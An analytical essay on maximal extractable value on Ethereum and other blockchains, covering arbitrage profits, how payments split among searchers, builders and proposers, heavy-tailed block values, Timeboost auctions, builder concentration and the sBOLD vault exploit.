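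The method probably overstates the profit on each trade it counts, because it uses the most favourable moment in hindsight and leaves out the cost of moving the price during the hedge. Wu and colleagues therefore call their figures upper bounds. Mancino and Sevim describe the same total as a lower bound because many trades go undetected. This is also reasonable, since in the pool that Ladóczki and colleagues studied, strict rules of this kind flagged 31% of the trading volume as cross-venue arbitrage, while the model with jumps implied 58%. The $233.8 million is better read as a central estimate with large errors in both directions.

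### What the searchers earned

The total comes from 7,203,560 trades with a combined volume of $241.7 billion. Earnings averaged about $32 per trade, or 0.1% of the amount traded. At that rate, a year's earnings would be roughly $148 million.

Wintermute, SCP and a searcher whom Wu and colleagues nickname Kayle took $170.8 million, or 73%. By the first quarter of 2025 their share had reached about 90%, and only 11 of the 23 searchers originally tracked were still active. Yet the number of daily trades, which averaged 5,000 to 6,000 in the third quarter of 2023, had increased 7.2 times by early 2025. Those counts include trades that Wu and colleagues later excluded from the profit estimate, so they measure trading activity rather than growth in profit.

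The payments to builders that Wu and colleagues list add up to $143.7 million, or 61% of searchers' revenue. That is about $91 million a year. Builders were paying proposers some $300 million to $500 million a year for block space at the time, so this one kind of trade could have covered between 18% and 30% of what they paid.

How much a searcher kept depended on its relationship with builders. These are the six with the highest revenue:

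| Searcher | Tie to a builder | Revenue ($ million) | Paid to builders ($ million) | Median margin per trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wintermute | Part of the same business | 71.4 | 47.1 | 20.9% |
| SCP | Part of the same business | 71.1 | 57.4 | 18.5% |
| Kayle | Apparently an exclusive deal | 28.3 | 16.0 | 27.9% |
| Shen | None known | 18.1 | 6.3 | 53.2% |
| Lucian | None known | 10.9 | 3.9 | 45.8% |
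| Galio | None known | 9.9 | 4.5 | 31.7% |

Among all 19 searchers, most independents had median margins of 30% to 70%, while most of those who sent the bulk of their trades to one builder had margins of 20% to 40%. The independents paid builders 37% of their total dollar revenue, and those who relied mainly on one builder paid 70%.

When Wintermute and SCP trade in blocks made by their own builders, they pay those builders nearly 90% of their revenue. This does not show that ties to a builder are bad for business, because much of the money is a transfer within one firm. The payments help the builder win the auction, which gets the searcher's trades into the block. Another searcher, Graves, paid builders about twice what it seems to have earned. Unless the revenue estimate is badly wrong, some of that money presumably came back to it in ways the ledger does not record.

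The independents' higher margins may also come more from what they trade. Wintermute and SCP mostly make large trades in major tokens, where they earn less than 0.1% on a typical trade. Many of the smaller searchers trade obscure tokens, where price gaps are wider but a large order would move the price too much.

### Gaps between blockchains

The same token can also have different prices on two blockchains, in which case both trades in an arbitrage are public. In *Cross-Chain Arbitrage*, Öz, Mazorra and colleagues (2025) searched nine blockchains for pairs of trades by the same trader that formed a loop, matched in size to within 0.5% and happened close together. They found 242,535 arbitrages from September 2023 to August 2024, with a volume of $868.64 million and a net profit of $8.65 million. They describe these figures as a lower bound because they looked only for loops of two transactions.

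Traders made two thirds of these arbitrages with tokens they already held on both blockchains, and the median time between the two halves was nine seconds. For the rest, they moved tokens from one blockchain to the other partway through, which took a median of 242 seconds and gave rivals time to close the price gap first.

This is a much smaller business than arbitrage against centralised exchanges, but traders kept 86% of their revenue, while the searchers in Wu and colleagues' study kept 39%. Competition may have been weaker, and several of the blockchains process transactions roughly in order of arrival, so there is less opportunity to charge for a place at the front. The 86% is not adjusted for the risk of holding tokens on several blockchains. Average daily volume rose 5.5 times over the year, and five addresses made more than half of the trades.

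### Evidence from 2026

Nobody seems to have published a market-wide total for arbitrage against centralised exchanges after March 2025, but the trade has continued. Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues examined 1.7 million swaps, worth about $9.4 billion, in four ETH pools in the summer of 2026. When Binance's price had moved by more than 0.1% in the previous minute, traders who bought after a rise or sold after a fall got a slightly better price from the pools than Binance's, even after the pools' fees. Traders going the other way got a price about 0.035% worse than Binance's.

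These results do not give a profit figure, because the study did not try to separate arbitrageurs from other traders or subtract arbitrageurs' payments to builders. Multiplying the older total by the growth in trade counts would not give a reliable figure either, since volatility and the profit per trade may have changed.

### Who pays for correct prices?

Many researchers, including Ladóczki and colleagues, treat this arbitrage as benign. Only arbitrage keeps an automated market maker's prices in line with the outside market, and without it users would trade at prices that drifted further and further away.

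Liquidity providers still pay for this arbitrage, though for some of them fees more than cover the losses. In one large Uniswap pool that Milionis and colleagues studied, fees exceeded losses to arbitrage by about 8% of the pool's value over the year to July 2022. But *Not All LPs Are Equal* (2026) cites Fritsch and Canidio's finding that losses exceeded fees in many of the largest pools. Providers who lose money must eventually leave or charge more, and then ordinary traders share the cost.

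Providers may also not notice their losses to arbitrage. In the pool Milionis and colleagues studied, movements in the price of ETH accounted for 99.991% of the variation in returns, so a provider who checks only the value of the deposit has little chance of spotting a steady loss.

The objection also doesn't justify all of the searchers' gain. Their trades move the pool's price towards one that anyone watching Binance can already see. Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues found that Binance's price did not keep moving in the traders' favour in the five seconds after these trades executed, so the traders were profiting from the pool's outdated price rather than from a forecast. If the fastest searcher had not traded, the next one would usually have made much the same correction in the same block, so being first determines who gets the money but adds almost nothing to the accuracy of the price.

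There are two rough ways to estimate how much of these earnings comes from speed. One is to calculate how much less a liquidity provider would need to charge if its prices were stale for one second instead of 12. In Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues' model, the margin needed to break even in a calm market falls by 73% to 85%, depending on the share of orders from better-informed traders. The model holds that share fixed, although a faster market might well attract more arbitrageurs.

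The other approach is to look at what searchers pay for their place. The independents' 37% is more informative here because they had no obvious reason to subsidise a builder. It is probably too low for the major tokens, where competition is fiercest. Part of what the independents kept was also a reward for speed, but the rest had to cover their capital, equipment and the risk of holding tokens until they could hedge.

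### Prices the ledger does not contain

On the ledger, the trade in the worked example is a purchase of 3.467 ETH at an average of 2,013 USDC, from a pool that had been quoting 2,000. It looks like any other purchase of ETH. The trade was worth 24 USDC to the searcher only because the price on Binance was higher. If Binance had also been at 2,000, being first in that block would have been worth nothing to the searcher.

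A venue's supervisor cannot work out what control over the sequence of orders is worth from perfect records of every order alone. The supervisor would also need prices from every other market where the privileged party could trade, and some idea of when it traded there. Wu and colleagues could estimate the value because they had a detailed history of Binance's prices, but they still had to guess when the trades there took place.

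The value can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the venue. Öz and colleagues describe a burst of arbitrage between blockchains in a token called OMNI, which launched on 22 December 2023. The arbitrage collapsed six days later, when a centralised exchange listed the token.

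## How unevenly does the value arrive, and can it be predicted?

From 26 January to 1 February 2026, half of Ethereum's blocks paid their proposers 0.011 ETH or less (about $29), while the highest-paying block paid 69.06 ETH (about $182,000). In *The Brutal Hierarchy of Ethereum MEV*, the anonymous blogger ReldoTheScribe (2026) took these figures from 47,073 blocks in xatu, a dataset of Ethereum network records.

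| Share of blocks that paid this much or less | Payment (ETH) |
|---|---|
| 50% (the median) | 0.011 |
| 90% | 0.043 |
| 99% | 0.52 |
| 99.9% | 5.72 |
| 100% (the largest) | 69.06 |

The payments total 2,751 ETH, an average of 0.058 ETH per block, which is five times the median. The post does not give the share that came from the top 1% of blocks (471 blocks), but its percentiles can be used to calculate a minimum. A follow-up post lists the exact payments for five very large blocks. If the other 466 each paid the least that their percentile allows, the top 1% paid 774 ETH, or 28% of the total. A smooth curve drawn through the percentiles suggests the true share was closer to half.

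One week of data from an anonymous blog is thin evidence, and it relies on amounts that relays and builders reported. But larger samples are similarly uneven. Elowsson's *Properties of issuance level* found a median of 0.045 ETH and a mean of 0.12 ETH across about 2.7 million blocks from September 2022 onwards, with fewer than one block in five above the mean. In *Time to Bribe* (2023), the top tenth of MEV-Boost payments made up 61% of the value. Block Scholes' *Ethereum Staking Deep Dive* (2024) puts the 99.99th percentile at 28.9 ETH, about 260 times the mean. Elowsson's and Block Scholes' samples include ordinary tips, so they understate how uneven extractable value is on its own.

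Most of the unevenness seems to come from what builders bid for. A commenter in the forum thread *Is it worth using MEV-Boost?* compared auctioned blocks with blocks that proposers had filled themselves. The auctioned blocks had a median of 0.050 ETH and a mean of 0.112 ETH. The proposers' own blocks had a median of 0.011 ETH and a mean of 0.016 ETH, which are much closer together.

The 99th percentile depends heavily on the dates sampled. *In a post MEV-Burn world*, a forum post about a proposal to destroy part of these payments, counts about 423,000 payments between mid-August and mid-October 2023, of which 3,920 were above 1 ETH. That puts the 99th percentile just under 1 ETH. It was 0.52 ETH in the week described above, but the follow-up post, *Ethereum Mega MEV Events* (2026), reports 2.63 ETH for a 48-hour sample that began on 31 January. The median rose much less between those two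 samples, from 0.011 to 0.0175 ETH.

Watching a single validator may not reveal how unevenly the value arrives. Block Scholes calculated that a validator could expect to propose about 3.2 blocks a year in 2023. At that rate, it would wait about 31 years on average for a block in the top 1%.

### The arithmetic of a power law

The usual model for a heavy-tailed quantity is a power law,

P(G > x) = (m/x)^a

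where G is the value of a block, m is the smallest value at which the rule applies, and a is the tail exponent. A smaller a means a heavier tail. Each time x doubles, the probability falls by the same factor, 2^a, however large x already is.

The counts from 2023 give a rough estimate of the exponent a. There were 73,184 payments above 0.1 ETH, 3,920 above 1 ETH and 177 above 10 ETH. The count falls by a factor of 19 between the first two thresholds and 22 between the last two, which gives exponents of 1.27 and 1.35. The rule fails for small payments, since only 5.7 times as many blocks paid more than 0.01 ETH as paid more than 0.1 ETH.

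The formula also shows how the largest value grows with the size of the sample. Among n blocks, the largest payment will typically be near the level that one block is expected to exceed. Setting n(m/x)^a equal to 1 gives

x = m × n^(1/a)

With a = 1.2, the typical largest payment grows by a factor of 10^(1/1.2), or 6.8, when the number of blocks grows tenfold. A year's largest payment would therefore be about eight times a month's. By contrast, the tallest person in a city of a million is only a little taller than the tallest in a town of ten thousand.

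Averages settle slowly for the same reason. When a is between 1 and 2, the distribution has a finite mean but an infinite variance. If the variance were finite, the typical error of a sample average would shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data would halve it. Here the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/n^(1 − 1/a). With a = 1.2, that is one over the sixth root of n, and halving the error takes 64 times as much data. Most samples contain too few of the rare large values, so their averages are too low, and they jump when an enormous block arrives.

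Polygon, a cheaper blockchain linked to Ethereum, is an extreme case. *Quantifying MEV On Layer 2 Networks* (2023) reports that blocks with any extractable value had a median profit of two cents and a mean of $53.70, in data with one massive outlier. Daily totals were also skewed, with a median of $8,727 and a mean of $376,432, even though a typical day had about 10,000 MEV transactions.

The results are also sensitive to a. Between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of the week in January 2026, the exponent is about 0.96, and the formula has no finite mean when a is 1 or less. Real payments must have a finite mean, because a sandwich cannot take more than the victim's order and a liquidation cannot take more than the collateral. Any power law must therefore stop holding above some size.

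### Has anyone tested the power law?

Park, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Blockchain Untraceability with Plausible Deniability*, estimated tail exponents for the profits of 313,219 sandwiches on Ethereum and 55,482 arbitrages on the rollup Arbitrum, all from 2025. In the notation used here, their results are a = 1.23 and a = 1.24. (They report 2.23 and 2.24, the exponents of the density, which are one higher.) The two exponents come from different kinds of trade on different networks, yet they agree closely and nearly match the exponent for the block payments of 2023, which is some evidence that the tail really is this heavy.

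The evidence for a power law in particular is weaker. Park and colleagues rely on the tail looking roughly straight on a plot with logarithmic scales, but several other distributions look straight over a limited range. They also left out 43% of the sandwiches and 63% of the arbitrages because they lacked reliable token prices.

The main alternative is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. *Bitcoin After Block Rewards* (2026) uses one to simulate extractable value on Bitcoin, with 80% of blocks at zero and a standard deviation of 1.8 in the logarithm for the rest. Its parameters come partly from studies of Ethereum, but the lognormal shape is an assumption. The choice between a lognormal and a power law matters most for the largest values. Increasing the number of blocks from 10,000 to 100,000 would multiply the typical maximum by 2.7 under a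 lognormal with that standard deviation, and by 6.8 under a power law with a = 1.2.

A single lognormal for all blocks does not fit the week in January 2026. One that matches the median and the 90th percentile puts the 99.9th percentile at 0.29 ETH, about a twentieth of the actual figure. But a lognormal could still describe the large payments alone, or the week could be a mixture of calm and turbulent hours. The tail may also fall faster than a power law among the largest payments. The top five in the 48-hour sample were between 53 and 69 ETH, so the fifth largest was 77% of the largest. Under a power law with a = 1.3, it would typically be about 30%.

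The literature appears to contain no formal test of whether Ethereum's block payments follow a power law. Such a test can contradict what a plot suggests. *Bitcoin UTXO Values Are Heavy-Tailed but not Power-Law Distributed* (2026) applied the standard one to unspent bitcoin amounts at eight dates and found that they did not follow a power law, despite their heavy tail. For extractable value, exponents of 1.2 to 1.35 are a fair summary of payments up to some tens of ETH, but using them to predict payments far larger than any in the sample is guesswork.

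### Where the largest payments come from

When the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, crypto prices fell sharply and set off many liquidations. Block Scholes counted up to five liquidations in a single block on 9 November, including only ETH-backed loans on one lending platform. Payments to proposers peaked at 40 ETH for a block, and that payment came from an arbitrage between two on-chain exchanges rather than from a liquidation.

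The next burst began in March 2023, when USDC, a token meant to be worth a dollar, fell as low as $0.90. Arbitrageurs bought it cheaply elsewhere and sold it to on-chain pools that still quoted a price near $1, then did the reverse when the price recovered. At the peak, proposers received nearly 700 ETH an hour. An hour has 300 blocks, so this was about 2.3 ETH per block, or 20 times the usual mean. Some of this ETH came from searchers who sandwiched the arbitrageurs, and some from ordinary users who paid more because the network was congested.

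On 31 January 2026 proposers received 1,520 ETH, 55% of that week's total. ReldoTheScribe calls this 14 times the normal level, but seven times is fairer, since the other six days averaged 205 ETH. Four of the five largest payments came within about an hour and a half. The largest came the next afternoon, for a block of only 13 transactions. The posts suggest liquidations or arbitrage as causes, but these suggestions aren't based on an examination of the transactions.

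These clusters complicate the arithmetic above, which assumes that each block is an independent draw. If most of the largest payments come from a few market crises, how much a sample can tell us about the tail depends mainly on how many crises it includes, and 200,000 blocks from a quiet month contain far less information about the tail than their number suggests.

### What volatility can predict

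In the formula for liquidity providers' losses, arbitrage profit rises with the square of volatility, which helps to explain the heavy tail of profits. If the chance of a price move larger than r falls as r^(−b), and profit is proportional to the square of the move, then the chance of a profit larger than x falls as x^(−b/2). An exponent of 2.6 for price moves would therefore give an exponent of 1.3 for profits. Ladóczki and colleagues found that hourly price changes of several cryptocurrencies between December 2024 and January 2025 had much fatter tails than a normal distribution.

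Volatile periods also persist. Block Scholes found that extractable value in one epoch, a group of 32 blocks that lasts 6.4 minutes, strongly predicted its level in the next. This is partly because the trades themselves move prices. A liquidation can push down the price of the collateral and trigger further liquidations.

The value of individual blocks can be predicted only over a much shorter horizon. *Does multi-block MEV exist?* (2025), which covers about 4.3 million block slots from September 2022 to May 2024, found a moderate correlation between the payments for nearby blocks, but only up to three blocks apart. *Galaxy Era* (2025), a study of proposals to sell the right to fill future blocks, found that the correlation is stronger for the payments' ranks than for their amounts. This makes it easier to predict that the next block will pay more than usual than to predict how much more.

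Builders seem to learn a block's value late. *Galaxy Era* cites a finding that most bids arrive no earlier than about 2.5 seconds before the block is due. Prices on centralised exchanges keep moving until the last moment, which changes the profit from trading against them. Builders may also bid late to hide their intentions from rivals.

### Timeboost: paying before the value is known

Arbitrum sells priority in advance, so traders' forecasts can be checked against what they later earned. A single operator processes Arbitrum's transactions in order of arrival. Since 17 April 2025, under a system called Timeboost, it has delayed all transactions by 200 milliseconds except those of the trader who won the auction for that minute. Sealed bidding closes 15 seconds before the minute begins. The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, or a minimum of 0.001 ETH if there is no other valid bid.

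*TimeBoost* (Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) matches 43,248 of these auctions from August 2025 with the winners' trades. Most of the trading was cross-venue arbitrage, so the paper estimates the profit on each trade by assuming the trader reversed it at Binance's price five seconds later. It then compares profits with bids, leaving out trades that lost money.

| Period over which they compared bids and profits | Correlation with the winning bid |
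|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.17 to 0.32, depending on the bidder |
| 5 minutes | 0.62 |
| 30 minutes | 0.83 |
| 1 hour | 0.88 |

A correlation of 0.32 means that bids account for about 10% of the variation in profit from one minute to the next. Bids correlated more strongly, at 0.50, with the previous minute's profits. Bidders seem largely to have assumed that the near future would resemble the recent past, which works when profits follow a trend but not when they jump suddenly.

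Bidders revised their bids every minute, so by the end of a busy half-hour their bids had already risen in response to the profits at its start. The figure of 0.83 therefore does not mean that anyone could forecast profits half an hour ahead.

Mamageishvili and colleagues also tested volatility directly. In the pools that trade ETH against USDC, the variance of the price within a minute explained 33% of the variation in that minute's profit, while the price paid at auction explained 3%. This supports the theory that volatility creates the value. But forecasters can't know a minute's variance until the minute is over, and a simple model given that variance in advance would still leave two thirds of the variation in profit unexplained.

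It is unclear whether the bidders made money. From June to August, Wintermute earned an estimated $863,000 from its trades and paid $1.138 million for priority. The trading firm Selini Capital earned $1.074 million and paid $1.087 million. If only the profitable trades count, each firm earned more than $2 million. Mamageishvili and colleagues prefer the second measure because market makers sometimes trade at a loss to rebalance their holdings. That is plausible, but some of the losing trades were surely arbitrages that went wrong, and leaving them out makes the position look more valuable than it was.

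*The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Ferreira Torres, 2025) covers 494,608 auctions up to April 2026. The winning bid averaged 2.46 times the second-highest, and the median ratio was 1.61. Winners don't pay their own bids in this kind of auction, so bidding high costs nothing unless a rival also bids high. Even so, the gap suggests that bidders often disagreed widely about what priority during the same minute was worth. On average, winners used their priority in only 10.7% of the blocks in their minute, so the value was concentrated in brief moments even within a single minute.

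Around February 2026, Wintermute and Selini apparently began buying priority through Kairos, a reseller that had introduced a cross-venue arbitrage service that charged per transaction instead of per minute. The average auction price fell from between $10 and $30 to $5.65. One possible explanation is that traders prefer to pay after they see an opportunity. Another is that competition fell, because the two firms that used to bid against each other now often shared a supplier. Both explanations fit the data, but Messias and Ferreira Torres put more weight on the loss of competition.

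Some Ethereum researchers have proposed selling the rights to blocks in advance too. Mamageishvili and colleagues expect that this would reduce the auction's revenue and efficiency, because bidders would have to price a block about 12 seconds before they could see what was in it. According to *Galaxy Era*, the price of these rights would generally stay near the average expected value until about two blocks beforehand. Someone who bought earlier than that would pay about the average price and occasionally get a block worth 69 ETH.

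### Are consecutive blocks worth more?

Ethereum chooses its proposers at random, but *Exploiting Ethereum after “The Merge”* (Mancino, Leporati and colleagues, 2023) points out that the proposers are known two epochs in advance. A large staking company can therefore see that it will soon control several blocks in a row. *Galaxy Era* cites a run of 11 blocks on 4 March 2024 that had the same builder, BeaverBuild, and validators from the same staking pool, Lido.

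In theory, a run of consecutive blocks should be worth more than the same number of separate blocks. Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg explain in *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (2026) that trading fees make arbitrage work like an option, which pays nothing until the price gap exceeds the fee. Suppose the pool from the earlier examples charges its 0.3% fee and the price of ETH on Binance rises by 0.4% before each of two blocks.

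1. If two rivals control the blocks, the first trades on the 0.1% by which the gap exceeds the fee and makes about 0.5 USDC. The second trades on the whole of the next 0.4% and makes about 8 USDC.
2. If one party controls both blocks, it can keep everyone else's trades out of the first and wait. It then trades once, on a gap that exceeds the fee by 0.5%, and makes about 12.5 USDC.

Waiting is risky because the price could fall back, but this party can lose at most the first 0.5 USDC. If it had only one block, waiting would give the opportunity to somebody else.

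Other strategies work only with a minimum number of blocks. Some lenders value collateral at a pool's average price over a period. An attacker who controlled enough consecutive blocks could hold that price down, keep out the arbitrageurs who would correct it, and then liquidate loans that had been sound. A builder could attempt something similar without owning validators, but Jensen et al. (2023) note in *Multi-block MEV* that every proposer in the sequence would have to use MEV-Boost, take blocks from the right relays and accept the builder's bids.

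There is little evidence that anyone does this systematically. *Does multi-block MEV exist?* found that the average payment to proposers rose from about 0.05 ETH for single blocks to about 0.08 ETH in longer runs, but found no sign of a deliberate strategy. Market conditions alone may explain the increase, since busy periods could both raise payments and help builders with private order flow win several auctions in a row. The test could also have missed a deliberate strategy, because payments to proposers exclude what builders keep.

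If runs of consecutive blocks became more valuable, proposers would also have more reason to interfere with the draw that assigns blocks. Each block contributes to the random number that selects later proposers, so a proposer can change the result by skipping its turn. Someone who controls the last k blocks of an epoch can calculate all 2^k possible outcomes in advance and choose the best one, but loses whatever the skipped blocks would have earned. Alpturer and colleagues computed the best strategies for several assumed patterns of reward. The incentive to manipulate the draw was stronger when consecutive blocks were worth more than separate ones, and when the value of a skipped block partly carried over to the next. They call these models stylised because the effect is weak on Ethereum today. It might grow stronger if Ethereum sold blocks in advance and let buyers resell them, because a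 trader could then buy a run instead of waiting to get one in the draw.

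## Who ends up with the value?

Ethereum's developers separated builders from proposers so that small validators could earn as much per block as large ones. Finding and combining profitable trades takes capital, fast computers and good algorithms. A large staking company can spread those costs over thousands of blocks, but the owner of a single validator proposes about three blocks a year and would never recover them. If earnings depended on skill at extraction, people would move their stake to the most skilled operators until a few of them controlled the network. Mizrach and Yoshida trace the separation to a 2021 proposal by Vitalik Buterin that would let every proposer, large or small, accept the best builder's bid.

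Large proposers may still have an edge in timing. *Time to Bribe* found that bids kept rising after a block was due. On average they peaked 2.78 seconds into the 12-second slot, at slightly more than twice their level two seconds before the slot began. A proposer that waits for a better bid risks publishing too late for the network to accept the block. A professional operator with fast connections can probably wait longer at the same risk.

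### Following a dollar

A searcher first pays part of its gain to the builder. *Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, covers 2.2 million transactions from September 2024 to August 2025. Searchers extracted $168.5 million and paid builders $101.3 million of it, or 60%. The share was highest for sandwiches, at 90% to 95%. Anyone who sees the victim's order can work out the same attack, so searchers bid away nearly all the profit. The share averaged 67% for "naked" arbitrage, which does not directly follow a particular user's trade.

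That average counts a ten-dollar arbitrage as heavily as a million-dollar one. The post also gives the amount by which each arbitrage's payment fell short of 74% of its value. These shortfalls total $24.3 million, and searchers paid $18.3 million. The arbitrages must therefore have been worth between $51 million and $58 million, so builders received only about a third of the money. Presumably searchers paid little on a few very large trades. The same calculation puts the builders' share of sandwich profits at 80% to 89%, much closer to the average for individual trades.

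These shares also depend on how researchers value the profits. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, a post on the Flashbots forum, argues that public statistics on sandwich attacks can be badly inflated, and that attacks on thinly traded tokens are especially hard to value. If searchers' profits are smaller than reported, builders receive an even larger share of them.

For cross-venue arbitrage, Wu and colleagues' figures put the builders' share at 61%, including payments within the same business.

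The builder then pays most of what it receives to the proposer. Mizrach and Yoshida quote an estimate by EigenPhi for January and February 2023, in which searchers kept $7.3 million, builders $4.4 million and validators $30.3 million. (The published total is $48.3 million, but these amounts add up to $42.0 million, which matches the published percentages.) Builders therefore passed on about 87% of what they received. If that share still holds, a dollar of extracted value divides roughly as follows.

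| Kind of trade | Searcher keeps | Builder keeps | Proposer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich, average trade | 5 to 10 cents | 11 to 12 cents | 79 to 83 cents |
| Naked arbitrage, average trade | 33 cents | 8 cents | 59 cents |
| Naked arbitrage, all dollars together | about 66 cents | about 4 cents | about 30 cents |
| Cross-venue arbitrage, all dollars together | 39 cents | 8 cents | 53 cents |

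The last two columns are the least certain. The 87% is nearly four years old and did not come from cross-venue trades. More builders were competing for each block then, so they may pass on less now.

### From many builders to two

From September 2022 to May 2023, according to *Time to Bribe*, no builder consistently had more than 20% of the market. Many builders were anonymous, so some may have shared an owner. From January 2024 to April 2025, Beaverbuild built 44% of all blocks, Titan 34% and rsync 9%, according to Mizrach and Yoshida's counts.

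*Transaction Priority & Block Building on Ethereum* (Duschang, 2026) puts the latest shares at 47.6% for Titan and 26.0% for BuilderNet. BuilderNet is a network of builders, including Beaverbuild, that share the transactions they receive. Its software runs in secure hardware that is supposed to hide searchers' bundles even from the machines' operators. Counting BuilderNet as one builder therefore makes control look somewhat more concentrated than it is. Another recent paper puts the top two builders' share of Ethereum's blocks at 85% to 90% but gives no dates, so the two estimates are hard to reconcile.

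Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of firms' market shares in percentage points. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Mizrach and Yoshida report 1,245 for Ethereum's miners in the last month of mining and 1,009 for the ten largest validators in the month after. They write in their introduction that the index rose slightly, which contradicts these figures. For builders in 2024 and early 2025, the index was 3,186, about what three equal firms would score. Titan's and BuilderNet's shares alone contribute 2,942 points in 2026, so the market has not become much less concentrated since.

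So Ethereum has kept a large number of proposers, but most of them now publish blocks that one of two builders has put together.

### Exclusive order flow

Suppose two builders have the same public transactions and the same bundles from searchers, worth 0.05 ETH in total. One builder also has a bundle worth 0.03 ETH that nobody else has received. The other can't bid more than 0.05 ETH without losing money. The builder with the extra bundle wins by bidding just above that, and has almost 0.03 ETH left to divide with whoever sent the bundle. The proposer receives about 0.05 ETH for a block worth 0.08 ETH.

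The sender, in turn, has a reason to choose a builder that already wins often. A transaction sent to only one builder must wait until that builder wins a block. If each auction is independent, the average wait would be about 25 seconds at Titan's 47.6% share and four minutes for a builder that wins 5% of blocks. The most successful builder therefore attracts more exclusive transactions, which let it bid more and win more often, a cycle Duschang calls a flywheel.

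*Boost+* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that sending a bundle to only one builder works best when the bundle is valuable enough to decide the auction. When a bundle is worth little, or rivals have similar ones, the searcher may do better by offering it to several builders.

The main example is Titan's arrangement with Banana Gun, a bot that many people use to trade meme coins. Banana Gun combines its customers' orders for a coin into one bundle and sends it only to Titan. Few people trade these coins without the bot, so the bundle usually contains all of the trades in that coin's pool and does not conflict with anyone else's transactions. Any builder could have added it to its block. When Titan loses an auction, Banana Gun's customers have to wait, even though the winning block may have had room for their orders. Transactions sent only to Titan's rivals can be delayed in the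 same way when Titan wins.

Bypassing the mempool does protect customers from sandwich attacks, but a builder can offer that privacy without being the only one to receive the orders. Zhang and colleagues also point out that senders and builders usually settle these deals off the blockchain, so outsiders can't easily tell how they divide the money. The true split between searchers and builders may differ from the one in the table above.

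The builder market is concentrated, but its leader has changed. Beaverbuild was the largest builder until at least early 2025, and Titan has since overtaken it. A large searcher can take its order flow to another builder, so a leading builder has to keep its main suppliers satisfied. This may limit how much value the builder can keep, but the benefit goes to the suppliers rather than the proposer.

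### When builders trade for themselves

On BNB Smart Chain, a blockchain linked to the exchange Binance, builders began to take over the searchers' business. Wang, Li and colleagues report in *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026) that independent searchers made most of the arbitrage trades there until late May 2025, while builders took a share of the proceeds. Then two builders, 48Club and Blockrazor, deployed their own arbitrage programs on a large scale.

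The rules on this blockchain favour established builders. Only approved builders can take part, and they deal directly with about 40 to 45 validators, without relays. Competitors also have very little time. Wang and colleagues say a block arrives every three seconds, but the block numbers they list for mid-2025 to early 2026 imply an average of about three quarters of a second. An outside searcher has to find an opportunity and get it to a builder within that time, while the builder can add its own trade at the last moment.

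From April 2025 to February 2026, 48Club produced 46.6% of the blocks and Blockrazor 41.3%. Wang and colleagues attributed 9.63 million arbitrage trades to the two firms. After payments to validators, 48Club made about $1.68 million from these trades and Blockrazor about $0.55 million. 48Club kept 75% of the pair's profit, although it produced only slightly more blocks than Blockrazor and made fewer trades on some days. Wang and colleagues explained the difference by 48Club's better choice of trades, better pricing and more timely information.

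The total is small, about 23 cents per trade, and covers only these two builders. The paper also says that they captured more than 90% of all MEV profits on the blockchain, but it gives no profit figures for other builders or for searchers, so that claim is much less certain than the 75% figure. The ledger also cannot show who discovered each opportunity, and some of the trades may have come from outside searchers who had sold their ideas to a builder privately.

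Proposers also seem to have benefited less from competition than on Ethereum. Wang and colleagues write that proposers often had only one viable bid, or a best bid more than ten times the next, though they give no figure for how often this happened. The builder can then largely decide how much to pass on to the proposer.

### The sBOLD theft

On 18 November 2026, bots took about $3.42 million in eight minutes from sBOLD, an investment vault run by the asset manager K3 Capital. CoinLab's *K3 Capital pauses sBOLD after exploit drains about $3.42M* (2026) describes the method, based on an investigation by the blockchain analysis firm Bitquery. The price of depositors' shares in the vault left out small amounts of ETH collateral. An attacker could buy the underpriced shares, raise their price by converting the ETH into BOLD, a dollar-pegged token that the vault did count, and then cash them in.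 The money for these trades came from flash loans, which are borrowed and repaid within a single transaction, so copying the attack took little capital.

Other bots soon copied it. White writes in *K3 Capital's yield-bearing sBOLD vault drained in flash loan attack* that K3 paused the vault 40 minutes after the first transactions, long after the money was gone.

Radar Digital's *Ethereum* (2026) reports Bitquery's finding that one bot copying the original attack withdrew $1.91 million, or 56% of the total. The wallet that Bitquery linked to the first attack and another wallet it had funded together received about $520,000. Block builders received about $1.78 million because the bots bid against each other for early places in the blocks. Payments in one block reached 44 ETH, or about $77,000. Titan built most of the blocks that included the main bot's transactions.

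About 52% of the stolen money went to builders, who had not discovered the flaw. There is no evidence that any of them deliberately took part in the attack. Once several bots could carry out the same theft, places near the front of the block became scarce, and the builders were selling them.

According to K3, nearly all of this money was passed on to validators' fee recipients. If that is right, proposers who had signed their blocks without seeing the contents received about half of the proceeds of a theft. The relays' payment records could be used to check this. The total loss is fairly certain, since the security firm Blockaid separately estimated it at $3.43 million, but the figures for how the money was divided come only from Bitquery's analysis.

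### How much could a builder gain by cheating?

There is reasonable evidence that builders pass on nearly everything they receive, so their position may not seem very tempting to abuse. They kept about an eighth of their receipts in early 2023, and K3's account suggests that they kept even less of the sBOLD money. A builder that tries to keep more will lose auctions to higher bidders, at least where it has serious rivals. Net profit is therefore the right measure of what an honest builder earns.

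But the temptation to cheat depends on how much more a builder could earn by cheating. Suppose a searcher sends a builder an arbitrage worth $100,000 and offers $67,000 for its place in the block. The builder can see how the trade works. It could leave out the searcher's transaction and make the trade itself, which *Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions* calls defection. If the builder can reproduce 74% of the value, it makes $74,000 and gives up the $67,000 payment, so it gains $7,000. In general,

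gain from defection = γv − b, or zero if that is negative

where v is the value of the trade, b is the searcher's payment and γ is the fraction of the value that the builder can reproduce. Competition between builders doesn't remove this gain. If rivals have the same bundle, an honest builder may have to pass on nearly all of the $67,000 to win the block. A dishonest one has to outbid the same rivals, but it has $7,000 more to start with.

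The post estimates these gains for each kind of trade.

| Kind of trade | Paid to builders ($ million) | Possible gain from defection ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwiches | 57.8 | 7.3 |
| Naked arbitrage | 18.3 | 24.3 |
| Back-runs | 18.3 | 5.5 |
| Liquidations | 7.0 | 12.4 |

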